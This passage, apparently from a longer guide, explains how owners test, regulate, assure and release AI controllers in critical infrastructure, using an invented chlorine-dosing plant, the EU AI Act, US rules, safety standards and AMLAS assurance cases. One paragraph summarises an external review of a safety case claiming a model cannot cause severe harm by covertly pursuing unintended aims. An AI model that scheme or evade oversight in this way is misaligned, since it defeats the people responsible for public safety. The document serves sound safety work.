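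Operators' manual skills may fade within months of AI being introduced. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI for some procedures and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could account for some of the drop. But the doctors were experienced, and the result is a good reason to measure operators' manual skills before and after introducing AI.

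Operators won't get enough practice from real failures. If the invented plant's model hands back control four times a year and eight operators share the shifts equally, each operator handles one takeover every two years on average. The owner therefore has to schedule practice, including simulated storms, because dosing by hand is much harder in a storm than on a clear day.

### A simulator trial with planted errors

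The best way to find out whether operators can catch an AI's errors is to plant some in a simulator. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) shows how to do this. In the study, 35 clinicians each received nine correct and three deliberately wrong recommendations. The researchers told them that the AI could occasionally make mistakes, but not how often.

A quarter of the advice was wrong, far more than an owner would accept in service. Operators who see errors often probably stay more alert, so a trial like this may overstate the share they would catch when errors are rare. Long sessions with few errors are more realistic but take more staff time.

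Six of the invented plant's eight operators take part. Each completes 15 two-hour sessions over several weeks, for a total of 180 hours across the six. Ten of each operator's sessions contain one planted error that the limiter would miss, and the other five contain none.

| Event | What the operator should do | Sessions |
|---|---|---|
| The chlorine sensor reads 0.9 mg/L too high in a storm | Test the water by hand and take over the dosing | 20 |
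| Farm runoff uses up more chlorine than the model and limiter allow for | Notice the falling residual and raise the dose by hand | 20 |
| The pump delivers half the dose, and the AI gives no warning | Compare the tank level with expected use and start the standby pump | 20 |
| The model correctly raises the dose as the river gets muddy | Leave the model in control | 30 |

The process determines how long the operator has to catch an error. At the same rate, the residual falls from 1.0 to 0.2 mg/L in 80 minutes. Manual dosing, like the fallback, needs 30 minutes to work, so the operator has 50 minutes to notice the problem and start dosing.

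The owner writes down the pass criteria before the trial, because 54 successes out of 60 can easily seem good enough afterwards. The operators must keep the water safe in at least 58 of the 60 sessions with errors and intervene needlessly in no more than 3 of the other 30. Even if they miss only two errors in 60, their true miss rate could still be about 10%. The uncertainty is greater than this suggests, because all the results come from six people. The owner should not count on the operators for the 99% protection expected of the limiter.

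AI Frontiers recommends separate scores for cases where the AI does well, struggles or fails. The plant should also run the same events with the old controller. If operators keep the water safe in 59 sessions with the old controller and 55 with the AI, the AI has probably not made the plant safer, even if its ordinary doses are accurate.

The trial should record when each operator noticed the problem, when they acted and when the water was safe again. An operator who never noticed needs better information, and one who noticed but waited for a manager needs more authority. If someone pressed the wrong button, the screen probably needs changing. After making any changes, the owner should repeat the trial with different errors, because the operators will remember the old ones.

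## What laws and standards require before deployment

In many places, no AI law requires an owner to do any of this testing before connecting an AI model to a chlorine pump. Four kinds of rules affect the decision, and they differ greatly in force. Everyone covered by a binding law must follow it, and breaches usually lead to fines. A sector licence permits its holder to run a particular plant or aircraft under a regulator's conditions. Technical standards describe accepted engineering practice and are optional unless a law, licence or contract requires them. Voluntary guidance, such as the advice on AI in OT from CISA and its partners, has no legal force of its own.

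### When the EU AI Act covers infrastructure

The broadest binding law is the EU's AI Act of 2024. Most of its duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include AI meant as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, clarified the definition of a safety component. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only for non-safety aspects of tasks such as optimisation or convenience doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that this brings in systems that at first seem unrelated to safety.

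The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) take a narrower view. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the draft treats AI in critical infrastructure as high-risk only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity and the organisation using it is a "critical entity", designated under a separate EU directive on resilience. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission also wrote the draft before lawmakers adopted the amendment.

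If the invented dosing plant were in the EU, its model would probably be high-risk. Even if the supplier chose to state the model's purpose as saving chlorine, it would still qualify because a wrong dose could make people ill. The European Commission counts AI that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water as a safety component, so the objection that chlorine protects the people who drink the water, and not the physical integrity of the pipes, looks weak.

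The independent limiter makes the answer less certain. The Commission's draft excludes a maintenance model for gas pipelines, partly because separate safety systems keep working without it. The owner of the dosing plant could argue that the same is true of its limiter, though a wrong dose within the limiter's bounds would still reach the water. The limiter is the part of the plant that most needs to work, but it would fall outside the AI Act if it followed only fixed rules that engineers wrote, because the Act doesn't treat such software as AI.

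Whether a model is classified as high-risk can also depend on the size of the community it serves. The town of 3,000 people mentioned earlier might not be a critical entity, in which case the same model would be high-risk in a nearby city but not in the town, even though the town's water would be no safer to drink.

The Commission's examples also conflict in places. Software that finds anomalies in electricity-grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions, but not if it flags them for an operator to check. Many products do both. The Commission also accepts in the draft that an error in forecasting grid imbalance could affect the grid's stability, yet it excludes these forecasts from the high-risk category because they lack a direct link to harm. An owner whose system is near the boundary would be wise to treat it as high-risk, since a careful owner would want most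 of the required work done anyway.

### A traffic filter used for security

A traffic filter like Cloudflare's would probably not be high-risk under the Act. Networks that deliver web content can count as critical digital infrastructure, but a recital (an explanatory note before the Act's articles) excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. The European Commission applies this exclusion to a system that looks for intruders on energy networks, noting that the system works independently of the equipment controlling the grid.

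Cloudflare's filter wasn't independent in that way, because the web pages behind it went down when its scoring module crashed. If an ambulance service took emergency requests through one of those pages, the crash could endanger lives. A lawyer could then argue that the amended article on dangerous failures outweighs a recital, but the argument would probably fail because the draft guidelines call for a direct link to physical harm.

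Other EU law fills part of this gap. The NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity requires large content-delivery networks, energy companies and water suppliers to manage risks to their networks and plan how to keep services running. A 2024 implementing regulation also requires content-delivery networks to have procedures for controlling changes, which are much more relevant to what went wrong at Cloudflare than a rule about safety components.

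### What the Act demands and who checks

For a high-risk system, the supplier must run a risk-management process throughout the product's life. The supplier must identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, reduce them through design as far as technically feasible, and test the system against metrics and probability thresholds chosen in advance. At the dosing plant, this process should reveal that the system lacks a maximum dose and a pH input.

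The human oversight rules require a design that lets the people overseeing the system understand its limits, override it, stop it and stay aware of automation bias. The Act doesn't set a minimum share of errors that operators must catch, so an owner would still need something like the simulator trial to find out what share they do catch.

The Act requires the supplier to state the system's accuracy in its instructions, make the system as resilient as possible to faults, for example through backup or fail-safe plans, and protect it against attacks such as tampering with training data. The Act sets no minimum accuracy. A supplier could declare 99% for the dosing model, which would allow about 1,051 wrong doses a year.

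For most infrastructure AI, the supplier checks its own work before the product goes on sale, without an outside assessor. The Act's term for this is internal control. The amendment lists the types of AI that independent assessors, known as notified bodies, can apply to check. The list includes biometric systems, such as face recognition, and AI in certain regulated products, but not water or electricity control as such. National authorities can investigate a product once it is on the market. The EU's central AI Office has no exclusive authority over infrastructure systems, even when one company made both the system and the general-purpose model inside it.

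The owner must also follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. An owner can also take on the supplier's duties without meaning to. If the dosing plant bought a general forecasting tool and used it to set the chlorine dose, the plant could become the legal provider of a high-risk system.

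The amendment requires the original supplier to help an owner in that position by disclosing known limitations and failure modes and providing access for testing. But a supplier is exempt if it clearly ruled out changing its product into a high-risk system, so one sentence in the product's terms could leave the owner to do all the work alone.

### The dates after the 2026 amendment

The European Union's rules for high-risk AI systems in infrastructure were due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product such as a lift. It did so partly because the technical standards that suppliers need to show compliance were late.

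Systems already in service on 2 December 2027 are mostly exempt until someone significantly changes their design. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they change. A private water company that installed the dosing model in November 2027 could therefore run it for many years without meeting the new duties.

If adding the missing pH sensor counts as a significant change, the repair would bring the whole system under the Act, so the company might leave the flaw in place to avoid the paperwork.

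### What US documents require

The United States has no general law that requires approval of infrastructure AI before use. Much recent federal activity consists of guidance and promises.

NIST's planned profile for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure is still at an early stage and doesn't yet give owners any requirements to meet. NIST's April 2026 *Concept Note* page invites people to join a discussion group, and no draft appears to have followed. Sheh and Stanley want the profile to cover predictable behaviour, fail-safe operation and rigorous testing. They also hope to settle on common definitions, which would help where AI and plant engineers use the same word differently.

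NIST released the draft fourth revision of its OT security guide on 21 September 2026 and took comments until 30 November. The draft has more on water systems and on monitoring networks for intruders. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST planned in January to add guidance on AI and machine learning, but the September announcement doesn't list AI among the main changes. Readers who need detailed rules on learned controllers may want to check the draft before relying on it.

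A separate NIST draft on AI and cybersecurity covers AI that power grids use to balance loads, according to Covington's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The draft may help a grid company secure such a model, but a secure model can still have a dangerous design.

The White House has focused on the largest AI developers. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they have since accepted. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to have held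 a board committee meeting on compliance by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Some of the controls could matter to a utility that uses these companies' models, because they are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But an auditor who checks a language model at OpenAI won't see the permissions that a water utility gives its maintenance agent, and the firm that makes the dosing model hasn't signed the accord. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force. Even then, it would bind only developers unless lawmakers widened it to cover owners.

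| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Does it bind an infrastructure owner? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, but infrastructure duties start on 2 December 2027 | Yes, for high-risk systems in the EU |
| Commission guidelines | Draft published in May 2026 | No |
| NIST infrastructure profile | Concept note | No |
| NIST OT security guide, fourth revision | Draft, with comments closed | Only if a regulator or contract requires it |
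| White House accord | Voluntary, with the first deadlines on 31 December | No |
| CISA's joint guidance on AI in OT | Published | No |

### Aviation, nuclear power and water

Sector regulators often have more power over an AI system than any AI law. In aviation, a manufacturer must show that a design is safe before the aircraft can carry passengers. For large airliners, a failure that would cause a crash must be extremely improbable, which engineers usually take to mean no more than once in a billion flight hours. A learned controller has to meet the same target as the equipment it replaces.

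In the EU, aviation rules largely govern aviation AI. Most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to aircraft, but regulators must take its high-risk requirements into account when they write aviation rules. In November 2025 the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, published its first detailed proposal on how to show that aviation AI is trustworthy (NPA 2025-07). The proposal isn't yet a rule, but manufacturers can see from it what evidence the agency may expect.

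US nuclear plants need an operating licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), but not every later change needs its approval. Under 10 CFR 50.59, the operator must get approval first if a change would increase the likelihood of an accident more than minimally, or could make safety equipment malfunction with a result that nobody has evaluated. An operator might not need prior approval for a model that helps staff schedule routine maintenance, but would almost certainly need it for one that decides when to shut down the reactor. A May 2025 executive order directed the NRC to revise its regulations within 18 months, so operators should check the current wording.

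The advantage of the nuclear rule is that whether a change needs approval depends on what it could do to the plant, regardless of whether the supplier calls the product AI. But the owner usually makes the first judgement, and may not recognise a new kind of failure in a learned model.

US drinking-water law regulates the water much more than the software that controls its treatment. States license operators and review many changes to treatment plants, but a new model running on existing equipment may not trigger a review. If the model sets the chlorine dose too low, the regulator may find out only when the plant reports a low chlorine residual.

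A 2018 federal law requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks every five years, including risks to computers and automated systems. The town of 3,000 falls just below that threshold. Water systems covered by the law must certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that they have done the assessment, but the EPA doesn't approve their models. In 2023 the EPA tried to make states check cybersecurity during routine inspections, then withdrew the requirement after several states and water associations sued. NIST offers help, for example in the post *Securing Water and Wastewater Operational Technology Environments* (Tang, 2026), but it can't require utilities to take it.

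The rules for water treatment are weaker than those for aircraft partly because treatment plants differ in their rivers, pipes and pumps, while an airliner is one design sold many times. Even so, it would be hard to justify giving a dosing model for a large city less outside scrutiny than a minor change to an aircraft's flight controls.

### Why learned models fit badly into safety standards

Functional-safety standards cover equipment that has to act correctly to prevent harm, such as an emergency valve. IEC 61508, the parent standard for many industries, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. For a function that works continuously, SIL 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and SIL 4 requires fewer than one in 100 million hours.

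The dosing plant's target of one dangerous dose in ten years (87,600 hours) is slightly too lax to meet even SIL 1, which allows no more than one in about 11.4 years. By the zero-failure rule, showing SIL 1 by operation alone would take about 34 years without a failure.

IEC 61508 uses failure rates for random hardware failures and prescribes development methods for software. Engineers write down each requirement, trace it to the code that implements it, then review and test the code. These methods work well for a ten-line dose limiter because an engineer can point to the line that enforces the maximum.

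A neural network has no line of code that enforces a maximum dose, and none of its adjustable numbers does so by itself. Common measures of test coverage are also much less useful for neural networks. A test with one clear-water reading may run every line of the dosing network's code, giving 100% line coverage without testing storm conditions. The 2010 edition of the standard also advises against using AI for fault correction in safety functions rated above SIL 1.

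ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, divides AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop the first using existing safety standards. The second needs additional methods to show that it is safe enough, and no adequate methods are known for the third. The report also separates AI that performs a safety function from AI that can affect safety only indirectly, or that cannot affect it because other equipment isolates the AI.

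This supports putting the dosing plant's safety function in the limiter and treating the model as ordinary control, as long as the limiter and the model don't share a turbidity sensor.

A technical report is only informative, so it contains no requirements for an assessor to check. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to provide requirements, guidance and worked examples. Until the industry has experience with it, two competent assessors could reasonably disagree about whether the same learned model passes.

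### Whether approval should be compulsory

The best reason for compulsory approval is that the people who drink the water can't inspect the model, and the owner bears only part of the harm if it fails. A regulator could also examine a product once for all the small owners that lack the staff to do so, and might notice that 50 towns plan to use the same model. Waymo's freeway closures also support compulsory approval, since California's regulator took the cars off freeways while the company was still relying on updates.

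Approval also has a safety drawback when it delays a better system. In the earlier comparison, the AI reduced the time chlorine spent outside the target range by 30 hours a year, so a two-year approval process would mean 60 more hours outside that range. That delay is worth accepting if the review prevents a serious overdose, but not if reviewers only check that the forms are complete.

Fixed costs fall hardest on small utilities. A $200,000 review costs $0.20 per person in a city of a million and about $67 per person in a town of 3,000. If every update needs a new review, a utility may also keep using an old model with known faults. The EU's experience supports some of these complaints. In its amendment, the EU acknowledges that compliance was more burdensome than expected because standards were late and national authorities were slow to prepare. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils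 ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the US administration prefers to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

Even a strict regulator can approve a bad design. In 2017, the US aviation regulator certified the Boeing 737 MAX with conventional software that could push the nose down repeatedly because of one faulty sensor. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond correctly within seconds. The regulator had delegated much of the review to Boeing's own employees, so the approval was less independent than it looked. Two crashes killed 346 people. The repaired software compares two sensors, acts only once each time they indicate a problem, and leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it.

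This argument supports improving reviews, but doesn't justify going without them. Compulsory approval makes most sense for AI that controls a physical process and could injure people if it fails. A maintenance forecast that staff check before acting doesn't need compulsory approval. For small utilities, a regulator could approve a dosing product once, with stated operating limits, and quickly approve later updates that pass the same tests. Each plant would then only have to show that its sensors, fallback and river fit those limits.

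## Making and reviewing the case for release

An owner who has tested a model, repaired it and checked the law still has to decide whether to switch it on. The hypothetical treatment plant now has a hazard list, test results and a simulator trial, but nobody has yet shown that together they justify connecting the model to the pump. An assurance case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe and secure for a stated use. Engineers in nuclear power, rail and aerospace have long written assurance cases, which they usually call safety cases.

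### The parts of a case

The claim has to be specific enough to be proved false, such as "dangerous doses reach the water no more than once in ten years" rather than "the model is safe." The context lists the conditions under which the claim holds, such as the model's version and the range of water it may treat. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, usually by splitting the claim into smaller ones until a test or a record can settle each one.

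A good case also lists defeaters, which are reasons the claim might be false even if all the evidence is genuine. Engineers can answer a defeater with more evidence, change the design or the claim, or ask a manager to accept the remaining risk.

Many engineers draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate symbols for claims, context, assumptions and evidence. A small diamond marks a claim that still needs support, so a reviewer can see the gaps without reading every page.

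### Six stages for a machine-learning model

The best-known method for building such a case for a learned model is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out six stages. Engineers work through them while they develop the model, and each stage adds part of the argument.

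Stage 1 sets the system's requirements for the model. The acceptable level of risk comes from outside the method, for example from regulations or the existing system's record, which makes it harder for developers to set their own standard. Other equipment, such as the invented plant's limiter, can lower these requirements.

In stage 2, engineers turn that need into measurable requirements for the model's outputs. Some errors are much more dangerous than others. Hawkins and colleagues point out that reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is worse than reading it as 30. In clear water at the invented plant, a dose 1 mg/L too low leaves no chlorine, while one 1 mg/L too high leaves 2.0 mg/L, well within the limits. A requirement based on average error would count these two mistakes equally, so the plant needs a stricter requirement for doses that are too low.

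Stage 3 covers the data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough for the job. Engineers prepare one set for development, another for the developers' own tests and a third for verification. The people who gather the verification set look for realistic ways to make the model fail and keep the set hidden from the developers.

During stage 4, the developers train the model and log their choices, including why they picked one candidate over others that also passed. In stage 5, other people verify the chosen model with the hidden data, mathematical proof or both. The more harm the model could do, the more independent of the developers these people need to be. A colleague may be enough for a maintenance forecast, but a dosing model probably needs another organisation.

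In Stage 6, engineers put the model into the real system. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) added a log of assumptions about the hardware, sensors and software. In the paper's example, developers train a road-sign detector with one software library, but the car's computer needs a lighter one that stores numbers less precisely. The engineers therefore repeat the tests on the car's hardware.

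Making a safety case with AMLAS takes work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a full case for a pedestrian emergency braking system and reports that AMLAS produces 34 items of evidence. Engineers have also applied AMLAS to sepsis treatment and wildfire alerts. These projects show that people can use AMLAS, but not that systems with an AMLAS case have fewer accidents. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating the method.

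AMLAS mainly suits models that learn from labelled examples before they go into service. It would fit the dosing model but not the invented plant's maintenance agent, which uses a language model. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to models that learn by trial and error, but the adapted method has so far been applied only to a worked example of a delivery vehicle.

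A larger gap is that AMLAS covers only the model and leaves the rest of the system to other methods. York's companion method covers the whole system in eight stages. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) updated it in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*. One stage deals with how the system recognises the boundary of its approved conditions, how it crosses that boundary and what it does beyond it. For UK nuclear sites, Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) also recommends examining the whole system before the AI component. That order makes sense for a water plant too, because the worst flaw in the case below is in the wiring around the model.

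### A short case for the invented plant

Suppose the invented plant has added a pH sensor and retrained the model. An operator now sets the dose by hand whenever turbidity is above 10 NTU, because the old records contain only one storm muddier than that. The owner's engineers write this first draft.

| Part | First draft |
|---|---|
| Claim | Dangerous doses reach the water no more than once in ten years |
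| Context | Turbidity up to 10 NTU, pH within the tested range, every sensor working, and this version of the model |
| Argument | The model rarely sets an unsafe dose, and the limiter independently stops 99% of those it does set |
| Evidence | 110 days of shadow operation, including a winter, without an unsafe dose; 300 varied limiter trials without a miss |
| Stated doubts | The training data come from three dry years; the model and the limiter use the same chlorine equation |

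The draft looks credible, and all its evidence is true. Then a reviewer traces the cables and finds that the model and the limiter read the same turbidity sensor. The engineers could not have discovered this in the 300 trials, because they sent the limiter bad doses alongside correct turbidity readings.

The claim fails because of the shared sensor, which by the earlier calculation could let about one dangerous dose a year reach the water, more than ten times the number in the claim. Lowering the operating limit from 10 to 5 NTU wouldn't help, because the plant relies on that same sensor to tell when the water has passed the limit.

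The owner can change the design by giving the limiter its own turbidity sensor, of a different make and on a separate power supply, with an alarm when the two sensors disagree. The engineers then repeat the trials with stuck and dirty sensors as well as bad doses. Alternatively, the owner can keep the single sensor and change the claim. The old controller would run the pump, the model would only advise, and the owner would have to show that operators who test the water by hand can catch the model's bad advice. A claim of "no more than about one dangerous dose a year" would fit the original design but would be unacceptable for drinking water.

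Some risk remains even with the second sensor, because the model and the limiter still share a chlorine equation. The plant therefore needs its daily hand test and a manager who accepts that risk. The clean record and the limiter trials each give 95% confidence, so the owner can be only about 90% confident that both results hold.

### Arguments written to reach an answer

The people who write a case for release usually want the system to go into service. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that fuel had probably reached a hot pipe, a danger introduced by design changes decades earlier.

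The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005, which was the best chance to find the flaw. But Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for more than 30 years, and treated the case as paperwork. BAE left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, which was supposed to be the independent adviser, endorsed the work without checking it properly. Haddon-Cave suggested calling safety cases "risk cases" and keeping them short.

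The Nimrod case was an extreme failure, but the weakness is common. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists confirmation bias and poor treatment of uncertainty among the standard criticisms of assurance cases. Longer cases make both problems worse. Reviewers mostly work by hand, and *LLMs as Judges* (2025) notes that they may have to find the argument in hundreds of pages.

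Safety cases for AI have similar problems. Google DeepMind published one claiming that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that the case didn't define "severe harm", describe the whole system or give a date or condition on which it would lapse. DeepMind had listed some doubts itself but hadn't explained why the remaining risk was acceptable. The reviewers had no access to any hazard analysis behind the case, so they couldn't tell whether it was weak, strong or missing.

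The company argued in part that an AI would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm, because ordinary oversight stops people from causing it. The reviewers responded with the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, in which a faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers without anyone having to hide anything. This is a strong objection, and the reviewers found it by looking for counterexamples instead of checking the company's evidence line by line.

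This was one review of one case, and the reviewers couldn't tell whether the company had used the case to decide on release or had written it only as research. If it was only research, some of the missing details matter less. Barrett and colleagues also praise the company for publishing a case clear enough to criticise.

### What a good review adds

Independent reviewers help most if they do some of the analysis before they read the author's. At the invented plant, a reviewer would list ways the water could become unsafe before opening the owner's hazard list. Barrett's team went further and wrote counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a case does not justify release. An owner can pay someone to write the best argument against switching the model on. A reviewer asked only whether the case looks complete has much less reason to check physical details, such as which sensor a cable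 leads to.

Fixing the acceptance criteria in advance makes it harder to excuse a failure afterwards. Suppose the invented plant's model produces one unsafe dose, during a storm, in 110 days of shadow operation. Its supplier may suggest that the storm was unusual and should not count. The owner can refuse much more easily if both parties agreed on the criteria before the storm.

Some evidence has to stay confidential, for example because it would help an attacker. Barrett's team suggests that developers say what the hidden evidence is, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers under controlled access. If a supplier won't do this, the owner should treat any part of the claim that depends on the hidden evidence as unsupported.

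Review takes a lot of work. Six people each spent about a day a week for three months on the DeepMind case, or roughly four person-months, and had time for only one round of comments. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) argue in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* that the effort should be in proportion to the risk. A town of 3,000 might borrow an engineer from a neighbouring utility for a week, which would be enough time to check a short case and trace the cables. Reviewers can also save time by returning an incomplete case at once.

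People who make and review the case for release also need practice. Nuclear specialists have been practicing by writing a mock safety and security case for AI that monitors power plants in real time, as Nuclear News reports in *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026).

### Releasing the model in stages

Even a well-reviewed case rests partly on predictions. The owner can test them by giving the model authority gradually, with written rules for increasing or reducing it. These are the rules for the invented plant, which now has its second turbidity sensor.

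| Stage | To move on | To go back | Switch-off rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation: the old controller runs the pump | 110 days with no unsafe dose, including a winter with at least three storms | One unsafe dose sends the model for repair and restarts the count | Unplug the model's server and check that nothing else at the plant stops |
| Advice: operators see the model's dose and decide whether to use it | Operators pass the simulator trial, then follow no unsafe advice for three months | An operator follows unsafe advice | Remove the advice in the middle of a shift |
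| Limited control: the model sets the dose within the limiter's bounds, up to 10 NTU | Wider limits need new evidence and a new review | The limiter corrects three separate doses in a month, or any residual falls outside 0.2 to 4.0 mg/L | Run the old controller for one day a month |

The rule about storms will sometimes delay release. The plant has had about 3.3 storms a year, all in winter. If storms arrive at random, roughly one winter in three will have fewer than three, and the model will have to stay in shadow operation for another year. The supplier will be unhappy, but a winter with so few storms provides little evidence of how the model performs in them.

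The rule about three corrections is based on the clean record, which is consistent with at most one unsafe dose in 10,512, or 0.83 in an average month. A model with that rate would produce three or more in a month only about 5% of the time. The rule would therefore occasionally send a sound model back to giving advice, and the plant would lose a few weeks of better dosing, which is a small loss.

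An advisory stage is useful because operators can judge the model while they still make the decisions. The AMLAS guidance gives the example of a hospital that tries out an eye-disease model for six months, with clinicians free to override it. Because of automation bias, though, a clean record at this stage can't replace the simulator trial.

The same approach can work for a whole industry. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) orders nuclear uses of AI by safety risk, starting with systems that pose very little risk.

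### Changes that reopen the case

A case applies to one version of a system in one set of conditions. AMLAS requires engineers to repeat the deployment stage for every update to the model. They must revisit the case after retraining, even if the training data are the same. A model that keeps learning in service changes continually, so its owner would have to show in advance that every possible change is safe. Adelard considers this usually infeasible. The invented plant should therefore keep its model fixed between reviews.

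Changes around the model are easier to miss. At the invented plant, the owner should reopen the case in these situations:

- An engineer changes how the live data reach the model, for instance by averaging turbidity over an hour, which could hide the start of a storm.
- The plant fits a different make of sensor, or moves one.
- A new pump or housing estate takes the flow outside the tested range.
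- New farmland upstream changes how much chlorine the water uses up.
- The owner cuts the night shift, which the case relied on to test the water by hand.

Replacing a worn sensor with an identical one needs only a calibration check and a log entry. For larger changes, engineers can reduce how much evidence they have to review again by recording which parts each piece of evidence depends on. Switching to a different type of turbidity sensor casts doubt on the limiter trials, but not on the fallback's timing test if that test never used the sensor. The model can return to shadow operation until the review is finished.

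Experience with a system can also be a reason to reopen its case, even when nothing has changed. Paterson and colleagues describe a system for diagnosing prostate cancer that was already in clinical use when a hazard emerged that the original analysis had missed. The AI could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, so the team had to reassess the hazards.

Some changes are too gradual for anyone to report, so the case should also have an expiry date. For the invented plant, a sensible date would be the end of each winter, because the owner will then have new storm data to compare with the old claim.

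### The decision and who signs it

The owner can release the system as proposed, release it with limits, send it for repair or reject it. The first draft of the case for the invented plant should lead to repair, because the shared sensor invalidates its claim. If the plant adds a second sensor and new trials succeed, the owner should release the system with limits, starting with the advice stage and then allowing control up to 10 NTU. The owner should reject the system if the supplier won't provide essential evidence. The owner should also reject it if the model is safe but keeps the chlorine in range no better than the old controller, since the plant would then take on new risks without any benefit.

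A senior manager who answers for the water supply should sign the release decision. That manager needs the power to delay the project and pay for repairs, because otherwise the only practical choice will be to approve the release. The control engineer signs the technical argument, and the operations manager confirms that staff can run the plant without the model. The reviewer signs a separate opinion, including any disagreement, but doesn't approve the release, because people are less critical of a decision they share. The supplier can vouch for facts about its product but can't accept a risk on behalf of the people who drink the water. CISA and its partners hold people ultimately responsible for functional safety, whatever tools they use.

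The record should identify the exact model by the hash of its file and list the evidence, the limits, the expiry date and the rules for rolling back. For each remaining doubt, it should name the person who accepted it and give the reason. If the chlorine equation later proves wrong, an investigator can see whether the manager knew about that doubt or nobody had raised it. Operators need a one-page version at the console stating when to switch the model off and that they can do so without asking anyone first.
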